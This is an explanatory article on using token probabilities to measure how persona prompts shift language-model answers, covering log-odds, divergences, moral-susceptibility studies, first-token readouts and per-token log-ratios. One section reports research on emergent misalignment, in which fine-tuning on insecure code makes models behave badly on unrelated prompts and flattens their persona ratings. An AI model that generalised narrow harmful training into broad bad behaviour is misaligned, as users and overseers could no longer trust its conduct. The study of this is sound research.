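# Using token probabilities to study how personality prompts change a language model's behaviour

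## Personality prompts and next-token probabilities

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn language by repeatedly predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. A persona prompt is an instruction, such as "You are introverted" or "You are an economist", that gives the model a character, trait, role or social identity before it answers. Researchers use persona prompts to pilot surveys and to fill social simulations with artificial people. Companies use them to set a product's manner.

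A handful of replies is a poor guide to what a persona prompt does. The model samples its words partly at random, so two replies to the same question can differ even when the prompt is the same. The probabilities behind the replies vary less. Anyone with access to them can run the same question with and without the persona and measure how much the probability of each possible answer changes. The prompt without the persona, or with a bland one, is the neutral baseline.

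### From scores to probabilities

The unit that a language model predicts is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are a single token, rarer ones break into several, and a modern vocabulary holds somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 of them. For each token the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

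$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing* with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

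To write text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, divides every logit before the softmax, so that $u_i$ becomes $u_i/\tau$. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 puts each of the four words between 0.23 and 0.27. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals $(u_i - u_j)/\tau$. Halving the temperature therefore doubles both this log ratio and a persona's effect on it, with no change inside the model, so comparisons need a common temperature, normally 1.

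Researchers mostly work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A certain token has log-probability 0, and less likely tokens have increasingly negative values; 0.44 becomes −0.82. The convenience shows once the text is longer than one token. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

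$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \log P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

In the textbook example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all". The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34, and log-probability −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Since every factor is below 1, a long text has a very low probability even when each token is easy to guess. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, or a log-probability of about −69. Comparing a short reply with a long one by total log-probability would mostly compare their lengths, so researchers usually average over tokens.

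In $P(w_i \mid \dots)$, everything to the right of the bar is context, including any persona prompt. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how changing one word of context can change the probabilities: after "Can you come", a model may assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order.

### Kinds of persona prompt

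In a chat product, the persona usually sits in the system prompt, which is text that the operator places before anything the user types to set the model's task, role and tone. It can be one line about being a helpful assistant, or it can be much longer. Jurafsky and Martin cite the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which runs to 1,700 words and includes an instruction to use a warm and empathetic tone in emotional conversations. Prompting changes the context, and therefore the values that the network computes as it produces an answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

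A baseline measured without a personality prompt is usually a measurement of the model's default persona, a helpful Assistant. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how pretraining gives a model a wide repertoire of characters and styles, and later training makes the Assistant the default among them. The paper also distinguishes the pattern of behaviour a model expresses from the system prompt written to elicit it, since the word "persona" is often used for both.

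Persona prompts come in roughly three kinds. Trait prompts, which are personality prompts in the strict sense, name a disposition ("You are introverted"). Role prompts name an occupation or function ("You are an economist") and elicit knowledge and vocabulary as well as a manner. Demographic prompts give an age, sex, religion or party, and the model has to fill in the attitudes from what its training text associates with the group. Real prompts mix the three. For example, "devout rural voter" is part trait and part demographic.

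This mixture calls for care because the kinds of prompt behave differently. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 57 persona attributes, from age and values to work and daily habits, in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one model, OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example instructions and replies strengthened the persona's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it reduced the contrast between stated genders in all three tasks. A finding about demographic prompts is thus weak evidence about trait prompts, and vice versa.

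Most psychologists describe personality traits using the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scheme grew out of statistical patterns in the words people use to describe themselves and each other. Each trait is a scale, not a type, and psychologists usually measure a person's position on it with a questionnaire. Respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with statements such as "I am the life of the party". "Introverted" means low in extraversion. Some studies of language models use other schemes. For example, *More Than Just Style* (2026) uses the contrast between Thinking and Feeling that the Myers-Briggs typology made popular.

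Two survey-style studies, both in circulation by 2023, made it standard practice to measure a persona's effect from answer probabilities. Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 first-person backstories based on real American survey respondents and recorded the probability of each candidate as the completion of "In 2016, I voted for". In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the log-probabilities of the answer letters on 1,498 opinion-poll questions and normalised them into a distribution. They found that prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's real opinions.

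### How a persona can reach an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a little of their structure is enough for what follows. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it from the point of view of a single token. The token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and around a hundred in large ones, and each layer contains two blocks: an attention block and a feed-forward block, also known as an MLP. Each block reads the current vector and adds its own result to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $l$ does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

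$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_i^{\,l-1}), \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into the logits for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted sum of information from them. It is the only component that moves information between positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). If "introverted" is the third token and the answer comes at the sixtieth, the word can influence the answer only if attention carries information forward from it, either directly or through the positions in between.

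Because every block adds to the same stream, the final logits are a sum of direct contributions, one from each attention head (the parallel units inside an attention block) and one from each MLP. These contributions can help identify which parts of the network influenced a particular answer, but they don't fully measure a block's influence, because a block can also act indirectly by changing the input to later blocks.

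### The argument in four premises

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 as its answer to "Do you enjoy large parties?", and 0.20 once "You are introverted" stands in front of the question. The figures are invented, but results of this shape are common, and it is tempting to conclude that the prompt has made the model introverted. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The prompt shifts the output distribution.
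2. The shift is due to the personality described.
3. The measured shift stands for behaviour.
4. The shift runs through an identifiable internal state.

Researchers learn little from the mere fact that a personality prompt shifts the distribution. The logits depend on the entire context, so almost any added sentence will move them, and even "The kettle is on" would probably change the probability of "Yes" slightly. The size and direction of the shift are more informative, and researchers express them as a change in log-odds or as a divergence between two distributions. The effect can be large. In one of the models in *More Than Just Style*, a prompt for Feeling raised the share of Feeling answers on a questionnaire from 47.8% to 95.7%, and a prompt for Thinking cut it to 2.2%. Zhou and colleagues stress that it is much easier to change a model's answers with a persona than to know what the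 changes mean.

Attributing the shift to the personality is harder, because other features of the prompt could also cause it. "You are introverted" makes the input longer, addresses the model directly, and places a word that often appears near "parties" in ordinary writing next to the question. Any of these might lower the probability of "Yes" by itself. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by comparing two prompts that differ only in the value of one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk. But when they reworded their prompts, a rule fitted to the effects under the old wording predicted the new effects less well than a rule fitted to the new effects, in all six models they tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often worsened the predictions less.

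*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tested whether simulated survey respondents could reproduce the correlations in one half of a human dataset as well as the real respondents in the other half did. The set-ups that most often did better than the real respondents mostly gave the model little or no demographic information. Close agreement with human data therefore does not show that the identity described in the prompt produced the agreement.

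Even when the personality in a prompt does cause a change in token probabilities, that change may not predict the model's behaviour. The probability of "Yes" describes one token at one position, whereas users read whole replies and agents take actions. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, the most likely first token does not reliably match the answer the model then writes. Two measurements of the same model can also disagree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly describes a group's 70–30 split on a question, but its individual answers, collected over many calls, do not match that split.

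Li and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for particular rude sentences could drop while its manner barely changed. They edited the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to make it forget an impolite persona. With one editing method, a measure of how much of the original rude replies they could still extract fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the model was still rude in other words, and a score for how far the persona had disappeared rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Because the experiment changed the weights and not the prompt, it bears on persona prompts only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A log-probability applies to only one of the many texts that could express a disposition.

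The fourth premise claims that the internal state carrying the persona is "identifiable". This means that researchers can locate something fairly compact in the activations, that it tracks introversion across different wordings and questions, and that removing it would bring the probability of "Yes" back towards 0.60. Without the word "identifiable", the premise would be as trivial as the first, because the persona can only reach the answer through some internal state. It is quite possible that "introverted" instead works through dozens of attention heads, each nudging a few related tokens, with no common quantity worth calling a persona.

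A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases using output probabilities, because both could produce the same 0.20. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) distinguish behavioural methods, which relate a model's inputs to its outputs and treat the model as a black box, from mechanistic methods, which look for the causal steps inside it. The party example has so far used only behavioural methods. To test the fourth premise, a researcher would have to read the activations with probes and then change them by steering or patching, which requires the model's weights or help from the company that holds them.

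## Measuring a persona's effect on a single answer

Suppose that "You are shy" lowers the probability of "Yes" to the party question from 0.60 to 0.20, the same invented figures as before. The simplest measure of this effect is the difference, a fall of 40 percentage points. But probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so a persona can barely raise the probability of an answer that the model already gives nearly every time. Researchers therefore also use measures based on ratios of probabilities.

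### Log-odds shift and divergences

Call the neutral probability of "Yes" $p_0$ and its probability under the persona $p_1$. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds shift is the change in their logarithm:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

In the example, the odds fall sixfold, from 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 to 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so $\Delta = \log(1/6) = -1.79$. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and the temperature is 1, the log-odds equal the logit (raw score) of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", so the persona has lowered that difference by 1.79.

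Many questions have more than two answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. With $P_0$ for the neutral distribution and $P_1$ for the persona's, the divergence of the persona from neutral is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_a P_1(a)\,\log\frac{P_1(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

Each answer $a$ contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the persona to its probability without it, weighted by its probability with the persona. Here the sum is 0.20 × log(0.20/0.60) + 0.80 × log(0.80/0.40) = −0.220 + 0.555 = 0.335. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2; 0.335 nats is 0.483 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.382 nats, and papers differ in which one they put first, so a KL value is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. KL can also be infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to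 an answer that the other allows.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P_0 + P_1)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, M)$$

The average distribution in the example is 0.40 "Yes" and 0.60 "No". The two KL terms are 0.092 and 0.081, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.086 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. Neither divergence shows the direction of the change, so a persona that raised "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.80 would get the same score as the shy persona.

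These measures can disagree about which persona is strong. The table adds three invented cases to the first.

| Neutral → persona | Change in p(Yes) | Log-odds shift | KL, persona from neutral (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.79 | 0.335 | 0.086 |
| 0.98 → 0.89 | −0.09 | −1.79 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 0.90 → 0.98 | +0.08 | +1.69 | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 → 0.70 | −0.20 | −1.35 | 0.154 | 0.032 |

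The same sixfold drop in odds lowers the probability of "Yes" only to 0.89 when the baseline is 0.98. The first two personas are equally strong by log-odds, but the first is more than three times as strong by KL divergence. The last two rows could be an outgoing and a shy persona answering the same question. The outgoing persona has the larger effect by log-odds because it cuts "No" from one answer in ten to one in fifty. The shy persona has the larger effect by every other measure because it changes more answers, about 200 in a thousand compared with 80.

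Log-odds are the better choice when questions have very different baselines or when the answer of interest is rare. However, they can make tiny changes in probability look large. Moving an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.006 shifts its log-odds by 1.80, but a user would see only about five more instances in a thousand responses. Anyone reporting one of these measures should also give $p_0$ and $p_1$.

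### Which tokens count as an answer

Before applying the formulas, researchers have to decide which tokens count as "Yes", since a vocabulary usually contains several versions, with and without a capital or a leading space. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) accepts all such variants for each answer and discards every other token, such as the "As" that opens "As an AI model I cannot...". Researchers then usually rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

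Rescaling can hide part of a persona's effect. Suppose that, with the shy persona, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06, "No" 0.24 and "Well" 0.70. After rescaling, "Yes" has a probability of 0.20, as in the example, but the figure now describes only three replies in ten. The result should include the total probability on valid answers, because a persona that makes the model chattier can change that total a great deal.

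### Moral susceptibility and robustness

Rating scales allow a finer measurement than "Yes" and "No". Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing 100 different personas. The questionnaire has 30 scored items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with a rating from 0 to 5. Most of the personas in such a collection are roles, not traits; one is "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". The prompt told the model to begin its reply with the rating, so the next-token probabilities of the six digits give the whole distribution of ratings at once. A softmax over the log-probabilities of those six tokens, at any chosen temperature, gives each digit $n$ a probability $P_n$. The mean rating and the variance follow:

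$$\mu = \sum_{n=0}^{5} n\,P_n, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{5} (n-\mu)^2 P_n$$

If a persona gives a rating of 3 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, its mean rating $\mu$ is 3.3 and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.46.

The study then separates variation between personas from variation within a persona. Moral susceptibility, $S$, measures how much a model's ratings differ between personas. It is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' mean ratings of an item, averaged over the 30 items. Moral robustness, $R$, measures how consistently the model rates an item across repeated runs with the same persona. It is 1 divided by the average of $\sigma$, the spread of one persona's ratings of one item, over all 3,000 pairings of persona and item.

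Susceptibility compares personas with each other, not with a neutral baseline, so $S$ would be zero if every persona raised every rating by one point. The study reports ratings without a persona separately, and a persona can shift ratings far from these. Averaged over models, one persona picked for its strong effect raised the authority score from 2.55 to 4.58 and the purity score from 1.95 to 4.40.

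OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and sometimes a digit was missing. Costa and colleagues gave each missing digit the probability of the least likely token on the list. This is the highest probability the digit could have had, so the rule slightly overstates the model's uncertainty. They then repeated the calculation with missing digits set to practically zero. Even for GPT-4.1 Nano, the model most affected, robustness changed by less than 0.0037 and susceptibility by less than 0.000031. The 20-token limit seems to matter just as little for answer letters, which *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, consistently found among GPT-4o's top 20.

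*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead provisionally divides the probability left over outside the top 20 tokens equally among the missing options, capping each share at the smallest probability of any option that did appear. This can give an option far more probability than it could have. If the leftover is 0.02 and only option C is missing, C may receive all 0.02, even when the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.0005, which C cannot exceed. The difference would barely change an average rating, but it would change the log-odds of C by 3.7, twice the entire effect of the shy persona. Measuring log-odds shifts for rare answers therefore requires probabilities for the full vocabulary.

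The study's main comparison covers 15 models and uses sampled ratings because most providers did not supply log-probabilities. Each model answered every pairing of persona and item ten times at temperature 0.1, for 30,000 requests. The probability method needs only 3,000. The researchers used it for five OpenAI models to calculate how both measures change with temperature. Ratings sampled 50 times at three temperatures agreed well with those calculations.

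Robustness varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92, while the GPT models scored between 10 and 14, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models between 3 and 5. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini (Llama 4 Scout was almost the same) to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlation between the two measures across models was −0.03, so a robust model doesn't necessarily ignore its persona.

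The low temperature exaggerates the range in robustness. At 0.1, every log ratio between two digits' probabilities is ten times as large as at 1, so the 70–30 split above becomes 99.98 to 0.02. Robustness then mostly reflects how often a model comes close to a tie between two ratings. It fell quickly as the temperature rose, though the order of the five OpenAI models stayed the same.

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and susceptibility mainly to pretraining. The claim about robustness is plausible because the developer accounts for 96% of the variance in log robustness and model size shows no effect, but developers also differ in their training text and in many other ways. The claim about susceptibility has weaker support, since model family accounts for 54% of the variance and a permutation test with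 15 models found no significant effect (p = 0.14). That test is too weak to rule out an effect of family.

### Persona-model collapse after fine-tuning

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, applied the same protocol to models that further training had damaged. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful material, such as code with security holes, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. The researchers took GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and sampled about 30,000 ratings from every version.

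The copies trained on insecure code gave more ratings at the ends of the scale. GPT-4o originally gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The mean KL divergence of the original models' ratings from those of the insecure copies was 2.03 bits, against 0.57 bits for the secure copies and 0.19 bits among the original models. This calculation puts the original distribution first, the reverse of the worked example, so the divergence is large when the insecure copies rarely give the middle ratings that the original models often gave. The researchers first added one to every rating count to prevent infinite values.

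Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise in susceptibility as a loss of nuance. A higher $S$ doesn't necessarily mean better role-play, because two personas that used to rate an item 2 and 3 contribute more to $S$ once they rate it 0 and 5, even if the model no longer represents anything about them beyond a crude for or against.

Much of the lost robustness comes from fine-tuning itself, since the copies fine-tuned on secure code lost 60%. But when repeated ratings disagreed, those of the secure copies mostly differed by a single scale point (67–71% of cases), while those of the insecure copies often differed by two or more (49–74%). The pattern also appeared in GPT-4o with a Big Five questionnaire, where susceptibility rose by 88% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 1% after fine-tuning on secure code.

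Controls make a general breakdown unlikely. Accuracy on a knowledge test showed no detectable loss, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 out of 300 simple look-up questions correctly in the same digit format. With other harmful training data, including bad medical advice, susceptibility rose by only 4–16%, though those runs also used gentler training settings. In one Qwen model, activations for 1,000 personas varied along fewer effective directions after training on insecure code. This reduction was larger than the secure copy's by about 7 percentage points in the last layer, but by half a point when averaged over all 94 layers.

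It is less clear whether the personas themselves collapsed. Most insecure copies also gave high moral ratings, with little difference between them, when they weren't role-playing at all. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a collapse of the default Assistant persona, but a general drift towards extreme ratings could produce much the same data.

### Does the first token match the written answer?

The system draws a model's answer token from the model's probabilities at that position, so those probabilities determine how often it produces each token. But when the first token doesn't determine the answer, its probabilities may not show which answer the model will give.

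*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the wording of demographic prompts affects simulated opinions, includes the most encouraging check of log-probabilities against sampled answers. The researchers asked the open model OLMo-2-7B each survey question 100 times with different random seeds, then compared the answers with the distribution implied by the log-probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.025. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far along the answer scale it moves. By comparison, random answers were 0.25 from those of human respondents in the same study.

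A distance of 0.034 is about as small as this test could produce, because with a true split of 60–40 between two answers, the share in 100 samples differs from the true share by about 0.04 on average by chance alone. However, Lutz and colleagues tested only one model, and they instructed it to answer with one of the listed options in a fixed format, which left little room for a preamble.

Older results showed much worse agreement. *My Answer is C* compared the most likely answer letter with the written reply on 414 opinion questions, using six chat models from 2023. The two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain much of this mismatch. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but its first-token probabilities still ranked the letters. Other replies began with a preamble such as "Sure". Stricter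 instructions reduced the mismatch in most models, but showing a sample answer increased it in five of the six. After a sample that ended in "Answer: C", C was the most likely letter about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, while its written answers remained more evenly spread.

Even a perfect readout will sometimes disagree with a sampled reply. If a model is split 60–40 between two answers, a single sampled reply will differ from the more likely answer 40% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of testing models for misgendering, derives a minimum rate of disagreement that depends on the probability of the most likely token. Sampling can't explain the Llama 2 figures, because the main experiment always took the most likely token at each step of the written reply.

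Larger and better-trained models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two failures. The likely first token may not be an answer at all, or it may only look like one, as when "A" opens "A possible answer could be C". They start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities for the next token. Across 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning, this raised average accuracy in all eight models, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). The weights and the questions stayed the same, so reading the first token without this opening had badly understated what Gemma could answer.

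The remedy works less well for personas. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten open models playing individual American and German respondents, collecting 32 million simulated responses. They also relabelled the answer options and reversed their order, then measured how consistent the answers were on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Adding the fixed opening "My answer is" raised this only to 0.32, while making the model fill in one valid option inside a short structured reply raised it to 0.74. The structured reply also matched individual respondents' votes much better, and they advise against using token-probability methods to simulate surveys.

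The advice applies only partly to measuring a persona's effect. If a model has wrong ideas about voters, an accurate readout of its answers won't match human voters, so a poor match doesn't show that the readout is wrong. The low agreement across answer formats is more serious, since a persona effect that depends on whether "Yes" is option A or option B is hard to attribute to the persona. But the structured reply also consists of tokens drawn from probabilities, so its success suggests that the problem is where and how researchers read the probabilities, and that they could read them inside such a reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) similarly found that in the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers, both were about equally robust to changes in the question.

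Reasoning models are harder to measure because they write out a train of thought before answering. Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning. By then the reasoning may have made one answer nearly certain, and the probability applies only to that particular piece of reasoning. The overall probability of "Yes" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, $\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid r)$. In practice, a researcher has to estimate it by sampling many replies and averaging, which loses most of the method's savings in computation.

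### Who provides log-probabilities at the end of 2026

OpenAI still provides log-probabilities, but not for its reasoning modes. Its API reference, *Create a model response*, lists an option for including them. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide current in late November 2026, says developers must remove that option unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but the two strongest models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not, so they can't provide log-probabilities. Support has also been uneven across earlier models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several GPT-5 models returned the log-probability of the chosen token but produced errors when asked for those of the alternatives, which a persona measurement needs.

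The older models that many studies used are being retired. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the five models used for the temperature curves for moral susceptibility.

Google offers log-probabilities through Vertex AI, its cloud service. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* demonstrates them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, the result includes the chosen token and the top candidates at each step. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, points out that a newer interface lacks the option. The evidence for Anthropic is older. *MORABLES* reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 did not supply log-probabilities.

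Without access to token probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This gives an unbiased estimate of each probability but a poor estimate of extreme log-odds. If the true probability of "Yes" is 0.98, there is about a one-in-eight chance that all 100 samples will be "Yes", making the estimated log-odds infinite. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read the logits for the entire vocabulary at any position, with no top-20 limit.

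## Measuring a persona's effect across a whole response

A shy persona may change whether a model accepts an invitation, how it words a refusal, what excuse it gives and how long the reply is. The probability of a single answer token reflects little of this. To measure the effect across a whole reply, researchers run the same text through the model once with the persona prompt and once without, then compare the probabilities token by token.

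### The per-token log-ratio

Let $c$ be the persona prompt, $x$ the user's message and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the reply. The per-token log-ratio is

$$r_t = \log P(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token, the same in both runs. A positive value means that the persona makes the token more likely at that point. Suppose a user invites the model to a party and the reply is "No, thanks". The probabilities are invented.

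| Token | With persona | Without persona | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.10 | +1.61 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| thanks | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Whole reply | 0.135 | 0.054 | +0.92 |

The persona makes "No" five times as likely and has no effect on the comma. It halves the probability of "thanks", perhaps because a shy character tends to go on to an excuse. By the chain rule, the three log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole reply, 0.92, so the persona makes the reply $e^{0.92}$ = 2.5 times as likely. (A full calculation would include the token that ends the reply.)

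That sum describes one reply. To measure the persona's overall effect, a researcher samples many replies with the persona, computes the sum for each and takes the average. This average estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole replies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_1}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The first token of the example shows why. Half of the persona's replies open with "No", which has a log-ratio of +1.61. The other half open with something else, and those openings together have a log-ratio of log(0.50/0.90) = −0.59. The average is 0.51 nats, which is the KL divergence for the choice between "No" and any other opening. The true average can't be negative, even though the sum for a single reply can be. The replies have to come from the model with the persona, because averaging the same log-ratios over neutral replies would estimate the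 negative of the KL divergence in the other direction.

The summed divergence counts every difference in wording, so a persona that only swaps "Hello" for "Hi there" can score highly without a large change in what the model decides.

Researchers can also apply the sum to parts of a persona. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, delete one attribute at a time from a character description and measure how much less likely the model's reply becomes. For Guo Furong, a character in a Chinese role-play dataset, personality and skills mattered most in playful banter about martial arts, while her views on life and education mattered most when she gave guidance. They use only one reply per scene, normally the one the model writes by always choosing the most likely token. This reply isn't a random sample, so its log-ratio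 is a poor estimate of the KL divergence, but it may be good enough to rank attributes. When the researchers used poorer, randomly sampled replies, an average of about 3.7 of the top five attributes stayed the same.

### Which tokens depend on the persona

*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the per-token log-ratio the Personal Influence Ratio and the method for computing it PerContrast. The "persona" in this paper is a profile of the user or a sample of the user's earlier writing, not a character for the model to play, but the calculation is the same.

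A test of PerContrast checked whether high ratios pick out the right words. GPT-4o wrote a question and a short answer for each of 100 invented people and marked the words in the answer that reflected the person's profile. Human annotators checked the marks. About 200 of the roughly 800 tokens were personal. PerContrast, running on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, labelled a token personal if its log-ratio exceeded 1, meaning that the profile made it at least 2.7 times as likely. It had better precision and recall than either asking the same model to name the personal words or looking for words that appear in both the profile and the answer. Word matching found only 26.5% of the personal tokens. For a person who likes to sew, it would miss "stitch" in "I usually stitch clothes or crafts".

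The test was easy because the instructions to GPT-4o required answers that a reader could infer from the profile but not from the question, which makes the personal words stand out. PerContrast still made mistakes, mostly near the threshold. Tokens with ratios well above 1 were nearly always personal.

The tokens that depend on the profile vary with the task. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the personal tokens in writing tasks reflect habits of style, such as starting posts with "No joke" or using "Undeniably" in abstracts. In conversation, they reflect content, such as suggesting a dance class or a concert to someone who loves lively settings. These examples don't show how common each pattern is, but a training experiment is consistent with them. When the researchers gave high-ratio tokens more weight in training Qwen3-4B, the overlap between its output and users' real text, measured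 by METEOR, rose by 68% for product reviews but by only 4% for abstracts, which leave less room for personal style.

The paper also states a theorem that the ratio equals the profile's causal effect on the token, but the theorem as printed has the wrong sign. The paper defines the causal effect as the log-probability with the profile masked minus the log-probability with it visible, while the ratio is the same difference taken in the opposite order. Swapping the two terms in the definition fixes the error.

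The repaired theorem is correct, but it shows only that any difference in the token's probability comes from changing the prompt, since the researcher changes nothing else. It doesn't show that the traits in the profile caused the difference. In the writing tasks, removing the profile cut the average prompt from 1,364 tokens to 96, so the prompts with and without it also differed greatly in length and number of examples.

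### Direct and total effects

A more basic limit is that both runs use the same preceding text, even though the persona helped to shape it. In the party example, the persona makes the reply five times as likely to begin with "No,", but halves the probability of "thanks" after that opening. If "thanks" never follows any other opening, the share of replies that contain it rises from 5.4% to 13.5%. The persona's direct effect on "thanks", with the earlier words held fixed, is therefore negative, but its total effect, which includes the change in those words, is positive.

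The sum covers every token in the reply, but the high log ratios concentrate where the replies with and without the persona first diverge. After "Crowds exhaust me, so I'd rather", almost any model will continue with something like "stay home". These words get log ratios near zero, even if the model would hardly ever have written them without the persona. A high log ratio therefore means the persona adds something that the text so far doesn't already imply.

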